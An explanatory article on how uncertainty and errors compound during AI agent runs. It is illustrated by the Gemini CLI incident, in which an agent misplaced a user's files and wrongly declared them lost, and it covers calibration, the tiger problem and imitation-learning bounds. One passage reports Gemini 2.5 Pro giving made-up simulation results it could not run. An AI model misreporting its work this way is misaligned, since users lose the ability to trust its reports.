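# How uncertainty changes during an AI agent's run, and why errors compound from step to step

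## Episodes, errors and confidence, shown on a coding agent that lost a user's files

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and reading the results. It is built around a language model, a system that produces text one piece at a time. The model reads the task and a record of the run so far, then writes the next action, which may be a command for the computer, a web search or a question to the user. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before choosing again. A coding agent can repeat this loop dozens of times to fix a bug.

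An agent's uncertainty changes during such a run, because each result may settle an open question or raise a worse one. Mistakes also matter more in a loop than in a single answer, since later actions depend on earlier ones. Researchers use the term "compounding errors" for several processes that have little in common. A long task may fail because it offers many chances to fail. An agent may act for twenty steps on one false assumption. A model may make mistakes more often once the record it reads is full of its own mistakes. A system that copies expert behaviour may reach situations that no expert showed it. A fix for one of these problems may not help with the others.

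An incident from July 2025 turned on a single false assumption, and it is small enough to follow command by command.

### The Gemini CLI incident

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, which runs commands on the user's own computer. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, a summary of a report by the news site Mashable, Gupta called himself a "curious product manager" experimenting with vibe coding, which means describing software to an AI and letting it write the code. Readers of his write-up quoted many of the commands and messages in a Hacker News discussion, and frontpage has a copy of that discussion.

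Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files in it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The run then went roughly as follows.

1. The agent tried to rename its working folder. This failed, and the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was in.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, a command to create the new folder. The two dots stand for the folder one level up. The agent went on as though the new folder now existed there.
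3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file. Afterwards the working folder held subfolders but no loose files.
4. It tried to move the remaining subfolders individually.
5. It looked for the destination folder, did not find it, failed to undo the moves and gave up. "I cannot find your files. I have lost your data," it wrote, and it described the failure as irreversible.

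Gupta's write-up attributed the loss to a `mkdir` command that had failed without a visible error, so no destination folder existed. In this account, Windows then treated the folder's name as a new file name and gave it to each file in turn, and each file overwrote the one before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this version, in which all but one file was lost, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* also describes the data as destroyed.

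Gupta's theory was weak from the start. He warned that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. One commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that `move` refuses to send several files to a destination that does not exist, while another claimed that it creates the missing folder. They cannot both be right, but in either case no file would overwrite another. A third pointed out that even on Gupta's theory the last file should still have been on the desktop under its new name, and it was not there.

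The final comment in the thread contradicts the earlier account that the files were lost. It quotes a later GitHub comment in which Gupta said he "did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search", meaning the top level of the computer's main disk. So the files had gone to the wrong place but survived. Gupta apologised for the alarm and said the fault was still a real problem for users, though far less severe. This account is somewhat uncertain because the quotation is second-hand and ITPro describes Gupta's GitHub post as deleted.

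The request, the commands, the disappearance of the files from the working folder and the agent's closing message are all reasonably well established. If Gupta's later comment is genuine, the files were never destroyed. Why they ended up in the C:\ root can still only be inferred. One commenter suggested that `mkdir` had succeeded, but that the command ran from a different folder than the agent assumed, so the two dots pointed somewhere unexpected. This explanation fits the later discovery better than a failed `mkdir` does, but nobody in the thread proved it.

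### The parts of a run

An *episode*, or *run*, is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end. Gupta's episode began with his request and ended with the agent's apology. It consists of *steps*, and each step pairs an *action* by the agent with the *observation* that follows: a tool's output, a user's reply or some other change in the environment that reaches the agent. The *history* is the instruction and all the actions and observations up to a given point. If x is the instruction, a an action and o an observation, the history after step t is

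h_t = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_t, o_t)

and the agent chooses action t+1 on the basis of h_t. The *trajectory* is the complete sequence of actions and observations in one episode.

The history records what reached the agent, which can differ from the true state of the computer, and much of an agent's uncertainty comes from this difference. For example, a command may fail without the agent receiving any sign of it. One commenter in the frontpage copy of the thread had used coding tools that did not tell the model whether a terminal command had failed, and others that cut off so much of the output that it was useless.

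Writers on agents often call the agent's picture of the world its *belief*. The word covers any assumption the agent's actions depend on, and need not imply a mental state. At step 3, the `move` command depended on the assumption that a folder existed in a particular place.

That assumption was a *hidden error*, an error that no observation has yet exposed. After the first `move`, the agent saw that the loose files were gone from the working folder. It would have seen this whether the move had succeeded or had put the files in the wrong place, so the new information didn't help it tell which had happened.

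If the agent had listed the contents of the folder one level up between steps 2 and 3, it would have found no "anuraag_xyz project" there and could have stopped with every file still in place. But a check is worth little if it relies on the assumption it is supposed to test. If the commenter's guess is right and the two dots pointed to the wrong location, a listing of `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` would have followed the same wrong path, found the new folder and reinforced the agent's belief that it was in the right place. A listing by full path, starting from the disk's letter, does not depend on where the agent thinks it is.

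A *recoverable error* is one after which the task can still be completed. Gupta's files were intact, so the error was recoverable throughout, but neither he nor the agent knew this when the run ended. ITPro reports a similar misjudgement from the same month, when an AI assistant on the coding platform Replit told a user named Lemkin that it could not roll back his database after a destructive change. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Recovery may also need help from someone outside the run. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that erased a production system because a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. The owner, Grigorev, got his data back with help from the support staff of AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

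The claim "I have lost your data" was therefore a second error in Gupta's run, which grew out of the first. The agent looked where it expected the files to be, found nothing and concluded that they no longer existed. Gupta then asked Gemini and Claude, a rival model from Anthropic, to analyse the failure, and later complained that their analysis had misled him further. The press reports followed. An error can keep compounding after the agent has stopped, once people and other models start from its conclusions.

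### Calibration and its measures

The agent was wrong, and it was also sure, first that the folder was in place and later that the files were gone. One case is not enough to judge confidence, because a 90% forecast can be good even when the event doesn't happen. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right.

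Suppose an agent runs ten commands, and before each one it states the probability that the command will have the intended effect. Four of the first five commands work, but only one of the last five does, so the overall success rate is 50%.

Three numbers describe how well the forecasts did. The *signed gap* is the mean stated confidence minus the observed success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, starts by sorting the forecasts into groups with similar stated confidence. In each group it takes the distance between the average confidence and the share that came out right, and it then averages these distances, weighting each group by its size:

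ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in group b and N is the total number of forecasts. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the stated figures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

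| Forecasts for the ten commands | ECE | Signed gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% for the first five, 20% for the second five | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 95% for the first five, 85% for the second five | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.8 |
| 20% for the first five, 80% for the second five | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2 |

A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of the commands worked, but it gives someone who has time to check only some of them no reason to check one before another. Forecasts of 80% for the first five commands and 20% for the second five are just as well calibrated, and they give a reason to start with the second five, which include four of the five failures. The AUROC of 0.8 comes from comparing each of the five successes with each of the five failures. The success has the higher forecast in 16 of the 25 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the failure has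 the higher forecast in 1. Counting each tie as half gives (16 + 4) / 25.

Forecasts of 95% and 85% are far too high, yet they rank the commands just as well. This error is fairly easy to fix when past results are available, because a fixed correction can turn "95%" into 80% and "85%" into 20% without changing their order. The bottom row shows how averages can mislead. A forecaster who gets everything backwards still has a signed gap of zero, because overconfidence on half the commands cancels underconfidence on the other half.

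Ten forecasts are enough for an illustration but far too few to judge an agent's calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes five forecasts of 80% will see exactly four successes only about 41% of the time. ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts, so published values may not be comparable.

It can also be unclear what an agent's forecast is about. "I am 99% sure that `mkdir` worked" could mean that the command ran without an error message, that the folder exists where the user wanted it, or that the whole job will end well. The same 99% can be well calibrated for the first claim and far too high for the last.

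### From single steps to the whole task

We can separate these claims by using two quantities. *Step confidence* is the stated or estimated probability that the current step is right. *Trajectory reliability* is the probability, given the history so far, that the whole task will succeed. In Gupta's run, each later command could look sensible on its own, and a step-by-step scorer might have rated each one highly. But the probability that the task would end as he wanted had already fallen sharply when the agent moved the first files to the wrong place.

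The *hazard* of a step is the probability that it fails, given that every earlier step succeeded. It is the tool for asking whether a task becomes riskier as it goes on. If λ_t is the hazard at step t, the probability of getting through n steps without any failure is

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_n)

With a constant hazard of 2% per step, an agent gets through 50 steps without a failure about 36% of the time. This is a useful baseline because the chance of success falls only with the number of steps, not because the agent gets worse. A rising hazard would mean that later steps are riskier than earlier ones. It could not show that errors cause further errors, because the hazard counts only runs in which nothing has failed yet. To test for that, a researcher has to compare how often the same step fails with and without an earlier error, in otherwise similar runs.

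An agent's hazards are unknown to it, but it may have a confidence score for each step. Multiplying the scores so far gives the *prefix product*, a simple estimate of trajectory reliability. Small miscalibrations compound in this product. If an agent reports 99% confidence at each step but the true figure is 98%, the prefix product after 50 steps is 61%, while the true reliability is 36%.

The prefix product can also be too low, because it counts every failed step as the end of the task. The agent in Gupta's run failed to rename its folder at step 1, but this did no harm because the agent noticed the failure and could try something else. Such recoverable errors are common in agent work, so an estimate of reliability has to allow for them.

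One commenter in the thread said that instead of doing this arithmetic, people who reason well keep a rough sense of how many shaky assumptions they have accumulated and stop when there are too many. The commenter added that stopping at the right moment "is only possible if you know when you're guessing". So how useful all these quantities are depends on where the confidence scores come from.

### Three sources of a confidence score

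*Token probabilities* are the source that takes the least extra computation, almost none, because the model calculates them as it writes. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it computes a probability for each token it might write next. A researcher can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, take the lowest one, or measure how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives. But the user of a commercial model can get these probabilities only if the provider releases them, and they measure how predictable the wording was. A model that could just as well have written "Done" or "The folder is ready" splits its probability between the two, though it is no less sure of the fact. Conversely, a `move` command in the standard form has very predictable tokens whether or not the destination exists.

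To measure *agreement between repeated samples*, the researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers match. This requires no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take about ten times as much generated text as one, and somebody must decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. An agent's proposed commands can be compared safely without running them, but comparing their outcomes means running each in its own copy of the environment, because executed commands change the computer. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the samples share. If the history implies that the folder exists, ten samples drawn from that history will probably all move the files.

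*Verbalized confidence* is a probability that the model states in words or figures when asked. It works with any model that can answer a question, and it requires one extra line of output or at most one extra call per step. However, the figure is generated text, and only a comparison with outcomes can establish whether "90%" corresponds to nine successes in ten. In its last message to Gupta, the agent gave no percentage but expressed near-certainty about a loss that had not happened.

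Researchers developed these scores mainly for single answers to single questions, and the scores carry over poorly to agents that work through long exchanges. One reason may be that a score for the wording of the current command doesn't necessarily reflect doubt about earlier steps. In Gupta's run, the doubtful point was an assumption from an earlier step.

### Uncertainty that information can remove

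Before the agent typed its first `move` command, it could have found out whether the folder existed with a single listing. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty *epistemic* because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself. The textbook example is whether a fair coin will land heads, and whether a busy server will drop an agent's next request is similar. Better information may give a more accurate probability for such an event, but it can't determine the outcome in advance.

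Unlike a system that gives one answer and stops, an agent can act to reduce its uncertainty, by opening a file, running a test or asking the user what he meant. Some actions are worth taking just for what the agent learns from them, even if they don't directly advance the task. An agent that keeps explicit probabilities over the possible states of the world can update them after each observation using Bayes' rule.

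An agent can learn by acting only if it first treats the matter as open, and in Gupta's run it never did. It was wrongly confident, so an instruction to "check when unsure" might well have changed nothing. The order of actions also matters. Before step 3, the agent had one narrow question to answer, about a folder in a known place. After the moves, the question was where on an entire disk the files had gone, and an action that actually overwrites a file can make that permanently impossible to answer.

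Whether uncertainty counts as removable also depends on the agent's permissions. In its closing message, the agent said that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder, although its own commands had just sent files there. No action it was permitted to take could now reveal where the files were. Gupta, who had access to the whole disk, searched it and found them.

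## Updating a belief step by step in the tiger problem

It is hard to say how sure Gemini CLI should have been that its folder existed, because nobody in the thread knew how often such commands fail without a visible error. The tiger problem is a puzzle in which all the probabilities are given, so we can calculate exactly what an agent should believe after each observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) used it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* to explain how to plan with unreliable sensors and movements, such as those of a robot finding its way around an office building.

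An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. It earns 10 points for opening the door with the reward, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger and loses 1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side 15% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

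### The belief state and Bayes' rule

The puzzle is an example of a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard mathematical model of an agent that has to act without seeing the true state of the world. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on anything earlier. A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the possible states: tiger on the left or tiger on the right.
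- A, the actions: open left, open right, listen.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, and opening a door relocates it at random.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω, the possible observations: a sound from the left or from the right.
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

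The agent's *belief state*, b, assigns a probability to every state. In the tiger problem, the probability that the tiger is on the left is enough to specify b.

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It first works out where the action may have left the world, before taking the observation into account:

b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

It then multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, and divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

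b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / Σ_s″ O(s″, a, o) · b̄(s″)

The second formula is Bayes' rule, with b̄ as the probability before the observation and b′ as the probability after it. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so in that case b̄ is the same as b. The agent starts at 0.50 and hears the tiger on the left:

0.85 × 0.50 / (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85

A second sound from the left takes the belief to 0.97:

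0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97

If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two cancel out:

0.15 × 0.85 / (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15) = 0.50

If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected value of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. This is positive only when p is above about 0.91.

| Sounds heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Entropy, in bits | Expected value of opening the right door |
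|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | 0.61 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | 0.20 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | 1.00 | −45 |
| Left, left, left | 0.995 | 0.05 | +9.4 |

The belief depends on how many more sounds came from one side than the other, not on their order. An agent that heard "right, left, left, left" should hold the same belief as one that heard "left, left", because both heard left two more times than right. So the agent can discard its history and keep only the belief without making its later decisions worse. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*.

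Kaelbling and colleagues calculated the best plan for an agent that plays indefinitely and values later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. The agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. If its hearing were only 65% accurate, it should wait for a difference of five.

### Entropy and information gain

The third column of the table gives the *entropy* of the belief, a measure of how much uncertainty is left:

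H(b) = −Σ_s b(s) · log₂ b(s)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain. The *information gain* of an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, so the first sound gives 1.00 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits.

The second sound may give a negative amount. If the agent has heard the tiger once on the left, it should expect another sound from the left with probability 0.745 and a conflicting one with probability 0.255. Agreement lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.20 bits, while conflict raises it to 1.00. The average is

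0.745 × 0.20 + 0.255 × 1.00 = 0.40

so the *expected information gain* is about 0.21 bits even though roughly one time in four the agent ends up less certain than before.

An observation never raises entropy on average, as long as the agent uses the right probabilities. The beliefs the agent might hold after an observation average out to the belief it held before: 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.50 = 0.85. Entropy is highest at a belief of 0.5 and its curve bends downwards on both sides, so spreading beliefs out around the same average lowers the average entropy. An irrelevant observation leaves the belief, and therefore the entropy, unchanged.

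A rise in uncertainty during a run is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. An agent whose belief drops from 0.85 to 0.50 after a conflicting sound is updating correctly. If it had ignored the second sound, it would have looked more confident but been wrong more often.

An action can add uncertainty by changing the world. Opening a door is an extreme case, taking the belief from 0.97 back to 0.50. A less obvious case is another example in the 1998 paper, a corridor of four cells in which every cell except the goal looks the same. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction, or nowhere if a wall is in the way. An agent that knows it is in the leftmost cell and tries to go right has a 10% chance of still being there. It can't tell from what it sees whether it moved, so its entropy rises from zero to 0.47 bits. Gemini CLI's attempt to create a folder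 was similar, because it might have failed and the agent had no observation that showed whether it had.

Agents can also use expected information gain to choose which question to ask next. But a question can provide information without being worth asking. In the tiger problem, listening again is worth the 1-point penalty only if the new sound is likely enough to change which door the agent opens, or whether it opens one at all.

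### An agent that overrates its hearing

Now suppose that the agent treats its hearing as 95% accurate when the true figure is still 85%, and that it opens a door as soon as the expected value is positive. After one sound from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.95, so it calculates an expected value of 110 × 0.95 − 100 = +4.5 points and opens the right door. The true probability is 0.85, which makes the true expected value −6.5 points. Over 20 games, the agent expects to meet the tiger once but meets it three times on average.

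The agent's haste is as much to blame as its overconfidence. An agent that planned ahead, with the same mistaken figure of 95%, would compare opening the door now with listening again. It would expect a second sound to agree with the first 90.5% of the time, which would make opening worth +9.7. If the sounds disagreed, it could start over. If opening a door ended the game, the agent would value listening again at about 8.5 points after all penalties, compared with 4.5 for opening at once. It would therefore keep listening until one side had a lead of two sounds.

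The hasty rule does no harm to an agent that knows its true accuracy either. At a belief of 0.85, the expected value of opening is negative, so that agent listens again, and it too waits for a lead of two. The agent opens after a single sound only when it has both faults. This is one reason it is hard to tell from an agent's calibration alone how much damage its overconfidence will do.

To learn that its hearing is worse than it assumes, the agent needs a record of how its hearing has performed. Examining its own reasoning wouldn't help, because the reasoning is fine and the number it starts from is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that software agents have the same problem, since introspection on the model cannot estimate the uncertainty that comes from noisy tools and changing environments. In the tiger problem, the agent can gather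 a record for a fairly small penalty by listening many times in a row without opening a door. About one pair of sounds in ten should disagree if its hearing is 95% accurate, and about one in four if it is 85% accurate.

### One recording, counted twice

An agent that knows its true accuracy can still become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it listens once, records the sound and later plays the recording back. If it treats the playback as a second sound, it applies the 85% accuracy again and reaches a belief of 0.97, when the evidence supports only 0.85. It then opens the door expecting +6.7 points, but the true expectation is again −6.5.

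The calculation that gave 0.97 multiplied the probabilities of the observations together. This is correct only if the observations are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true state is fixed, one observation carries no information about the next. Two separate acts of listening meet this condition, but a playback of the first sound doesn't, because it matches the original wherever the tiger is. Given the first sound, the playback has probability 1 in both states, so the correct update leaves the belief unchanged.

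The error in the belief grows with every repetition. A second playback of the same recording would raise the belief to 0.995, and more playbacks would bring it arbitrarily close to certainty, while the agent would still be wrong 15% of the time. Falling entropy would make this look like steady progress. Testing by listening many times wouldn't expose the problem either, because every playback is the same.

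Agents have many chances to make this mistake. Two web pages may repeat one press release, or a model may treat its own earlier summary of a document as further evidence for what the document says. Similarly, the Slashdot item about Gupta's lost files summarised the Mashable report, so a reader who counted them as two independent accounts would have been too sure that the files were gone.

### Language models with the belief and without it

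In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) gave the tiger problem to gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared three versions of an agent on the same 40 games. The first saw only the latest observation. The second kept a summary of its belief in its own words and rewrote it as it went. For the third, a separate program calculated the exact Bayesian belief and gave it to the model in place of the history.

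The first two versions never listened and opened a door on their first turn in every game, relying on a single reading that was 85% accurate. They succeeded in 32 games out of 40 and found the tiger in the other eight, so they lost an average of 12 points per game across all 40. The third version listened 1.45 times per game on average and succeeded in 38 games out of 40, or 95%, close to the 97% expected from a lead of two readings. When the program kept the belief fixed at 0.50, the model listened until time ran out in 23 games out of 25. So gpt-4o chose fairly sensible actions when it was given the correct belief, although its prompt gave no threshold for opening a door.

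The result is suggestive at best. When the researchers reran the setup with the exact belief for a different comparison, it succeeded in only 21 of 25 games. The test of the written summary may also have been unfair. Its beliefs scored as exactly 50:50 throughout, but the researchers also recorded 50:50 whenever they couldn't extract usable probabilities from a summary. On a larger problem, an attack on a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the three versions' scores overlapped too much to rank them.

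Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models and got much better results, at least for models that reason before answering. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, using fictional names so that a model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each model received the starting probabilities, the exact reliability of every experiment and the results so far, and gave a probability for each class. The researchers compared these answers with those of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

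Without written reasoning, all five models tested did badly. After several experiments, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's. Three of the models could also reason in writing before answering, and when they did, they came close to the exact probabilities however many experiments they had seen. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal agent over the whole sequence.

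The errors returned in harder worlds, where no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

These models had a great advantage over most agents because the researchers told them how reliable each experiment was, which is like knowing in the tiger problem that listening is right 85% of the time. A coding agent has no such figure for how reliably a silent `mkdir` means that the directory was created. If it assumes the wrong figure, it can do the arithmetic perfectly and still get the wrong answer, as when opening a door appears to have an expected reward of +4.5 but the true value is −6.5.

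### Keeping the belief over a longer run

An agent that updates a belief well when asked may still not hold a stable belief from one step to the next. Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite, and checked whether the answers could all be true together. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets of answers were contradictory for almost every model and rule they tested. When they asked the questions within one chat, contradictions fell to 10% of sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. An agent that splits its work among several separate model calls may therefore act on beliefs that contradict each other, even if the reasoning within each call is good.

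Models can also follow Bayes' rule less closely as a run gets longer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played repeated games in which they had to infer an opponent's type from its moves. The correlation between the changes in a model's beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule called for declined as the games went on, both for beliefs the models stated in words and for beliefs the researchers read from the models' internal activity. An earlier study with the same kind of measure, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), found that larger and more capable models follow the rule more closely. Greater capability may delay the decline in long games, but the earlier study did not test that.

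Telling a model to use Bayes' rule also isn't enough. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) covers simulated trials in which models judged a case after hearing evidence. The researchers selected trials whose pieces of evidence were roughly independent, so that simple multiplication gives approximately the correct belief. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the calculated ones, but every model deviated from the rule, even when explicitly told to follow it.

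Some developers now have an agent write down its belief at every step. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) carries forward a probability and a summary of the evidence for it. Its developers found that making the model explain each change encourages coherent updates, but they write that "we are not actually doing Bayesian inference in any technical sense". The model generates the new probability as text, and nothing in the procedure stops it from counting a repeated news story twice.

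### When stated beliefs and actions differ

An agent's written belief is useful to a person supervising it only if the agent acts on that belief. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models bet in the direction their own stated probabilities imply, and found inconsistencies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that people have the same trouble, because they too are imperfect at turning a vague belief into an exact number. An inconsistency therefore doesn't prove that the stated figure is meaningless.

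*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much a model's stated probability leaves out. The researchers gave models descriptions of patients from four medical settings. In one chat, a model stated the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and in a separate chat, it chose what to do for the same patient. The researchers knew each patient's true diagnosis.

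Suppose a model states a 70% probability that each of 100 patients has a condition, and decides to treat half of them. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has, about 70% of the patients in each half should have the condition. If instead 80% of the treated patients and 60% of the untreated patients have it, the model's choices reflect information that its stated probability omits. The researchers tested for this by checking whether the probability and the action together predicted the diagnosis better than the probability alone.

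An agent that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass this test. A second test therefore checks whether, as the agent's stated probability of the condition rises, its choices shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient has it.

The models' actions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models. A supervisor who sees only the stated probability may therefore underestimate what the model has learned from the case. Each test involved a single decision about one patient, so it is still unknown how large the gap would be after dozens of steps, when the agent's history includes its own earlier actions.

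## Error growth in imitation learning, from driving games to language agents

In the tiger problem, listening never moves the tiger, so a wrong belief does no harm until the agent opens a door. But a driver who steers slightly wrong soon sees a different stretch of road and has to steer from there. The first formal account of how errors compound in this way came from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns a task from examples of an expert doing it.

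In the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, the program learns from examples to predict the expert's action in each situation. The usual theory of prediction assumes that the program will later face the same kinds of situations it trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that an imitator breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it faces next. The resulting mismatch is called *distribution shift*, or covariate shift in many papers. For example, if the expert always kept to the middle of the road, no training example shows the view from the verge or how to get back from it.

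### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has T steps and each step has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 means the step is wasted. The expert always acts the same way in the same situation. In the situations the expert meets, the learner picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε at each step.

Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has met only the expert's situations. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. After that mistake the examples guarantee nothing, and in the worst case the learner wastes step t and every later step, T − t + 1 in all. Adding up over all the steps gives

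Σ_t ε · (T − t + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2 ≈ εT² / 2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner wastes about 5 steps per run on average in the worst case. If each mistake wasted only the step on which it occurred, the average would be εT, or 0.1 steps. About 10% of runs contain a mistake in both cases, but in the worst case a mistake wastes half the run on average. Doubling the length of the task doubles the smaller average and quadruples the larger one.

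Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π is the learner's *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) and π* is the expert's. This is twice the figure above because ε is now an average over the run, and the mistakes may all come early. A learner that errs 10% of the time at the first step and never again also averages 0.001 over 100 steps, but it could waste 10 steps per run.

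Errors grow quadratically in some problems, but in others the bound is far too pessimistic. A run of T steps can't include more than T mistakes, so the bound is of little use once T is larger than 1/ε. It also assumes that the learner never recovers from a mistake.

Ross and colleagues account for recovery by defining u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself then has an extra cost of at most uTε. If u is 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5 steps. If one mistake can spoil every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. So the cost stays low if mistakes are recoverable and the learner is accurate in the situations its own mistakes produce. Behaviour cloning does nothing to ensure that accuracy, because it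 trains only on the expert's situations.

### Exposure bias

A program that generates a sequence has the same problem when it trains with the correct previous item as its input and then has to run on its own output. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

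One task that fits this formula is to write 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while looking only at the last digit written. After one slip, every digit is wrong until a second slip corrects the sequence. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the program averages only 0.1 slips but 4.7 wrong digits.

In this example, the program is no more likely to err after a mistake than before one. This differs from self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely.

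### DAgger and the driving game

Ross and colleagues proposed to collect examples in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Their method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task while a program records every situation it reaches. Optionally, the expert takes control for a share of the steps, and this share shrinks from round to round.
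3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the researchers keep the version that does best in a final check.

In step 2 the learner carries out its own actions, including the wrong ones, and the expert provides labels afterwards. The examples therefore include views from the verge. With enough data and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one version of the learner will be nearly as accurate in the situations it encounters as the best available policy is on the whole collection. This guarantee is weak if even the best available policy is poor, for instance because the learner is too simple to copy the expert.

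The driving test used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human provided the examples with a joystick. The learner was a linear formula that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering position five times a second. The kart moved at a fixed speed. DAgger ran for 20 rounds, each with one training lap of about 1,000 examples.

Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the human's laps were very similar and the learner could learn little from them about recovering from its own mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that switches at random between several learned policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The test used one track and one human driver, and the game put the kart back in the centre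 after each fall, so no mistake could ruin the rest of a lap.

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its examples never showed what to do when standing next to it. The player trained with DAgger learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units per stage, on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units.

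The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter. The program used its guess at each letter to help read the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained on correct previous letters, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. A wrong guess did less damage here, probably because it didn't change the image of the next letter.

### When plain imitation is enough

DAgger needs an expert who can label thousands of unusual situations, which may be expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can often work well without these extra labels. They analysed training with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the learner by −log p when it gives probability p to the expert's action. Language models are normally trained with this loss too.

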